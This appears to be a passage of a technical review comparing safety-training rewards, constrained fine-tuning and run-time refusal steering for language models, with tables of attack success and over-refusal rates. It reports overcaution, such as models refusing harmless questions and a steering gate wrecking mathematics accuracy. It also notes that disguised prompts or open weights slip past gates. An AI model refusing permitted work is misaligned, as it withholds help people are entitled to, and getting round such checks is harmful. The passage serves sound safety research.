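reward = h · s

The safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high h by doing the task, or by explaining a refusal and offering a useful alternative. Here are four possible responses to the lock-picking question, with invented scores:

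| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer that seriously violates the policy | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation, and a safe but unhelpful response scores low. The last row shows a weakness of this method. The full answer beats the safe partial one whenever its safety score is above 0.67, so the safety grader has to be strict about small violations.

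Wrongly flagging a prompt as risky does little damage under this reward. If the training program flags the question about killing a Python process, the correct command still earns about 0.9 and a bare refusal earns 0.2. Llama 2's reward also depended on the response, but only to catch unsafe answers to untagged prompts.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models with a setup like that of OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent and graded the responses. The safe-completion model was slightly more helpful on both dual-use and benign prompts. It was also safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign ones. On malicious prompts, it scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 and was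 about as safe overall, though slightly less safe on requests for help with wrongdoing.

That last gain is partly due to the scale, which scores a hard refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and a suitable alternative 3. A model can gain a point or two by adding advice or an alternative to each refusal, without doing any more of what the user asked. The helpfulness averages also exclude unsafe responses.

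Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grades. They compared the two models' responses to prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

The differences between GPT-5 and o3 were larger. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. Its failures were also milder. On a set of 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of its unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the reward's effect.

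Even the controlled pair doesn't isolate the effect of the product h · s, because the supervised stage changed too. The new stage taught the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. A prompt gate with the same targets might have done nearly as well.

The method also still selects by prompt. Yuan and colleagues describe the reward for "each safety-related prompt", and each prompt has a category that determines which policy the grader applies. The policy still calls for a refusal if the user states an intent to do harm, even when the information itself would be allowed. All the test prompts were safety-related, so the results provide no evidence on whether the reward would protect performance in mathematics or coding. Using it on every prompt would mean grading every algebra exercise for safety, with no benefit for most of them.

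### Safety reasoning on every prompt

A model trained to check for safety only on dangerous-looking prompts may skip the check when someone disguises a harmful request. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains reasoning models to begin with a safety analysis on every prompt. It includes benign prompts in training so that the model can't learn to begin the analysis only when a prompt looks dangerous.

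They also want the analysis to be longer for more complicated prompts. Their theory treats a prompt as an equal mixture of one harmful idea and k harmless ones, so the harmful share is 1/(k + 1). Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the number of safety-related reasoning steps must grow at least in proportion to k for the model to refuse. On the most heavily disguised of three sets of prompts, safety-related text made up 24.8% of a small Qwen3 model's reasoning before refusals and 6.4% when the attack succeeded. This fits the theory, but a model that is about to refuse would probably write more about safety even if the theory were wrong.

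After supervised training on the new format, the model trains with GRPO on the sum of two rewards. The reasoning reward is 1 if the safety analysis suits the complexity of the prompt, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it is missing or incoherent. The answer reward is 1 or −1. On a harmful prompt the model earns 1 by refusing, and on a benign one by addressing the request. For the Python question, the totals would be:

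| Response | Reasoning | Answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line safety check, then the command | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Long safety analysis, then the command | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No safety check, then the command | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-line safety check, then a refusal | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Skipping the check thus costs as much as refusing a harmless request.

Wei and colleagues also ran GRPO with the answer reward alone, which amounts to an ordinary hard gate on the reward. The results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, in percent, were:

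| Training | Attack success on WildJailbreak | Safe XSTest questions not answered | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.3 | 0.8 | 63.0 |
| GRPO with the answer reward alone | 38.5 | 4.8 | 61.6 |
| RAPO | 7.4 | 9.6 | 60.3 |

(MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.) RAPO resisted attacks far better than the gated reward alone, but it failed to answer 24 of the 250 safe questions, compared with 12 for the gated reward. XSTest scores fell less for the other two models tested, dropping 6.4 percentage points from the original model for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 2.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

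Some of the gain in safety probably comes from the supervised stage. On the smaller Qwen3, attack success was 31.4% with plain GRPO and 15.8% with RAPO. When Wei and colleagues kept RAPO's procedure but used only the answer reward, the rate was 22.3%, so the reasoning reward accounts for 6.5 points of the reduction.

The paper's ablation gives little support to the argument for including benign prompts. When trained on harmful prompts alone, the smaller Qwen3 had an attack success rate of 14.7%, slightly lower than with the full mix. Its accuracy on general questions was 0.9 points lower, so the benign prompts may have helped preserve ability. The ablation does not include XSTest, the benchmark where leaving out benign prompts would be most likely to hurt.

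RAPO is also only a partial alternative to gating, because its answer reward still depends on whether the prompt is harmful. If a harmless prompt is wrongly flagged, the model still earns a point for refusing it. The safety analysis is not gated, so it adds text to the response to every request. The judge also matches the length of the analysis to the prompt's complexity rather than its harmfulness, so a long, innocent programming task calls for more safety reasoning than a blunt request for a bomb.

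### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Another approach leaves the training prompts unscored and measures what each update does to the model's safety. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a separate set of prompts with safe responses, and compare the model with a reference copy on each one:

Δ_i = log π_ref(y_i | x_i) − log π_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here x_i is a prompt in the safety set and y_i its safe response. Δ_i is positive if fine-tuning has made that response less likely. The usual safeguard limits the average of these values, but Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of examples that get much worse:

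share of examples with Δ_i > τ ≤ α

Suppose fine-tuning leaves nine of ten safe responses as likely as before but raises Δ to 0.9 on the tenth, which makes that response 59% less likely. The average Δ is 0.09. A second model with a Δ of 0.09 on all ten examples has the same average, but each response is only about 9% less likely. Both models meet a limit of 0.1 on the average. Only the second meets a rule that at most 5% of examples may exceed 0.1, because the first exceeds 0.1 on 10% of them.

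Training can't follow the gradient of such a count, which stays flat and then jumps. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count:

c = average of max(0, 1 + β(Δ_i − τ)) − α

Keeping c at or below zero guarantees that the share stays within its limit. In the main experiments, τ is 0.1, β is 10 and α is 0.05. With those values the ramp simplifies to 10 · max(0, Δ_i), so the constraint becomes a limit of 0.005 on the average worsening, with improvements counted as zero. Both models in the ten-example case would exceed this limit by the same amount. The experiments therefore tested a very strict limit on average worsening rather than a rule that singles out the worst cases.

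At each step, the training program first computes the ordinary update for the task. If that update would break the limit, the program adds the smallest correction that prevents it:

update direction = −∇L_task − w · ∇c, with w = max(0, (κ · c − ∇c · ∇L_task) / ‖∇c‖²)

The constant κ sets how quickly an update may approach the limit. The weight w plays the same role as λ · g(x) in a gated loss, but it comes from the measured effect on the safety set instead of a risk score. This could help where a prompt gate is weakest, such as when a gate like that of Goel and colleagues misses mathematics problems that look harmless but weaken a model's refusals. A constraint would respond to the weakened refusals even if the prompts looked harmless.

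For the main test, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three models on 5,000 supposedly safe responses from BeaverTails. They then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful and half from an ordinary task. With GSM8K as the task, the results, in percent, were:

| Model | Measure | Original | After safety training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
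| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | Harmful answers | 43.0 | 35.0 | 63.7 | 36.0 |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 28.0 | 17.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Harmful answers | 43.4 | 54.6 | 68.1 | 54.8 |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 38.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Harmful answers | 55.3 | 78.6 | 89.4 | 79.4 |
| | GSM8K accuracy | 18.5 | 17.5 | 35.5 | 26.8 |

The constraint kept the rate of harmful answers within about a point of the rate after safety training, although half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. But in mathematics, the smaller Qwen model scored 37 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning and no better than the original model. On two simpler tasks, classifying film reviews and news stories, accuracy was at most about 5 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

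However, the safety training itself made two of the three models more harmful. *DataRx* reports a similar result with supposedly safe examples from BeaverTails. A constraint that keeps a model close to a reference copy also preserves the copy's faults, and here it kept Llama 3.1's harmful-answer rate at 79%.

The method needs a separate safety set and roughly doubles the time per training step. Entesari and Fazlyab measure harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal. A developer could add harmless questions with good answers to the constraint set, which would penalise a model that began to refuse them.

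A gate with accurate labels has an advantage on mixed data like this because it can hold back the harmful examples while the model learns from the mathematics problems at full strength. The constraint instead corrects the combined update. The two approaches could also work together, with a gate handling the harmful examples it detects and a constraint limiting the damage from those it misses.

### Gating at run time

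A run-time gate can use much the same scores as a training gate without changing the weights. *REINS* includes the kind of comparison that the training studies lack, with the same intervention on the same model, gated and ungated. The intervention weakens internal features that support a harmful answer and strengthens features that accompany refusals. REINS-Gate applies it only to prompts whose own features resemble those of harmful prompts. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 base model, the results, in percent, were:

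| Measure | Original | Every prompt steered | Only flagged prompts steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful prompts answered harmfully | 90.3 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
| Harmless counterparts refused | 3.7 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Answers to multiple-choice questions changed | 0 | 26.4 | 0.1 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 50.0 | 45.4 | 49.9 |

The gate removed nearly all of the side effects with almost no loss of safety. It opened on 99.3% of the harmful test prompts and 3.5% of the others, but the conditions were favourable because the team had calibrated it on prompts from the same dataset as the test. The steering may also work less well on other models. On an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ungated steering reduced harmful answers only from 82.0% to 51.7%.

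This success doesn't show that a training gate would work. When a run-time gate stays closed, the model answers exactly as it would have without the gate. A training gate switches the loss off for unflagged prompts, but refusals learned from flagged prompts can still spread to them through the shared weights.

Run-time gates can also fail badly. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, tested CAST, an older method that steers the model towards refusal when a signal from one layer crosses a threshold. The threshold came from other data, and many mathematics problems wrongly triggered the steering. Llama 3.1's accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 74.6% to 0.4%.

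Their own gate averages a signal over all L layers:

s(x) = (1/L) · Σ_l cos(h_l(x), v_l)

Here h_l(x) is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer l. The vector v_l points from the average hidden state of harmful prompts the model answers to the average for those it refuses. The cosine is positive when h_l(x) points along v_l, and the gate opens when the average cosine is above zero. With this gate, GSM8K accuracy was 74.3%, almost the same as without steering. But the signal measures how close the model is to refusing, not how harmful the request is. If a prompt is disguised so that the model doesn't recognize the harm, the gate will tend to stay closed.

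The operator can change this gate's behaviour by moving one number. On Llama 3.1, Kwon and colleagues found:

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Flagged prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 96.7% | 64.7% |
| 0 | 76.5% | 95.9% |
| 0.1 | 67.4% | 100% |

If a gate used at inference spoiled mathematics answers, as CAST's did, an operator could raise the threshold or switch the gate off, and the next answer would be normal. If the same scorer had decided which training prompts got a refusal loss, the model would have learned to refuse mathematics problems. The developer would have to trace the refusals to the scorer, correct the labels and retrain from an earlier copy of the model.

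Once ALTSTEER's gate opens, the method steers the start of the response towards refusal and the rest towards a constructive alternative. This raised the share of Llama 3.1's responses to harmful prompts that contained a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. However, among responses with an alternative, the share that included harmful information also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because alternatives had become more common, such leaks rose even more steeply as a share of all responses. Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives in most of its responses, and the method brought no gain there.

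Training still has some advantages over run-time control. During training, correct labels on similar prompts can outweigh a few wrong ones, but if a run-time gate with a fixed threshold misclassifies a question, it will do so every time someone asks it. REINS also has to generate part of an unsteered answer first to find the features to suppress, and takes about eight seconds for each harmful prompt. If the model's weights are public, a user can run it without the gate.
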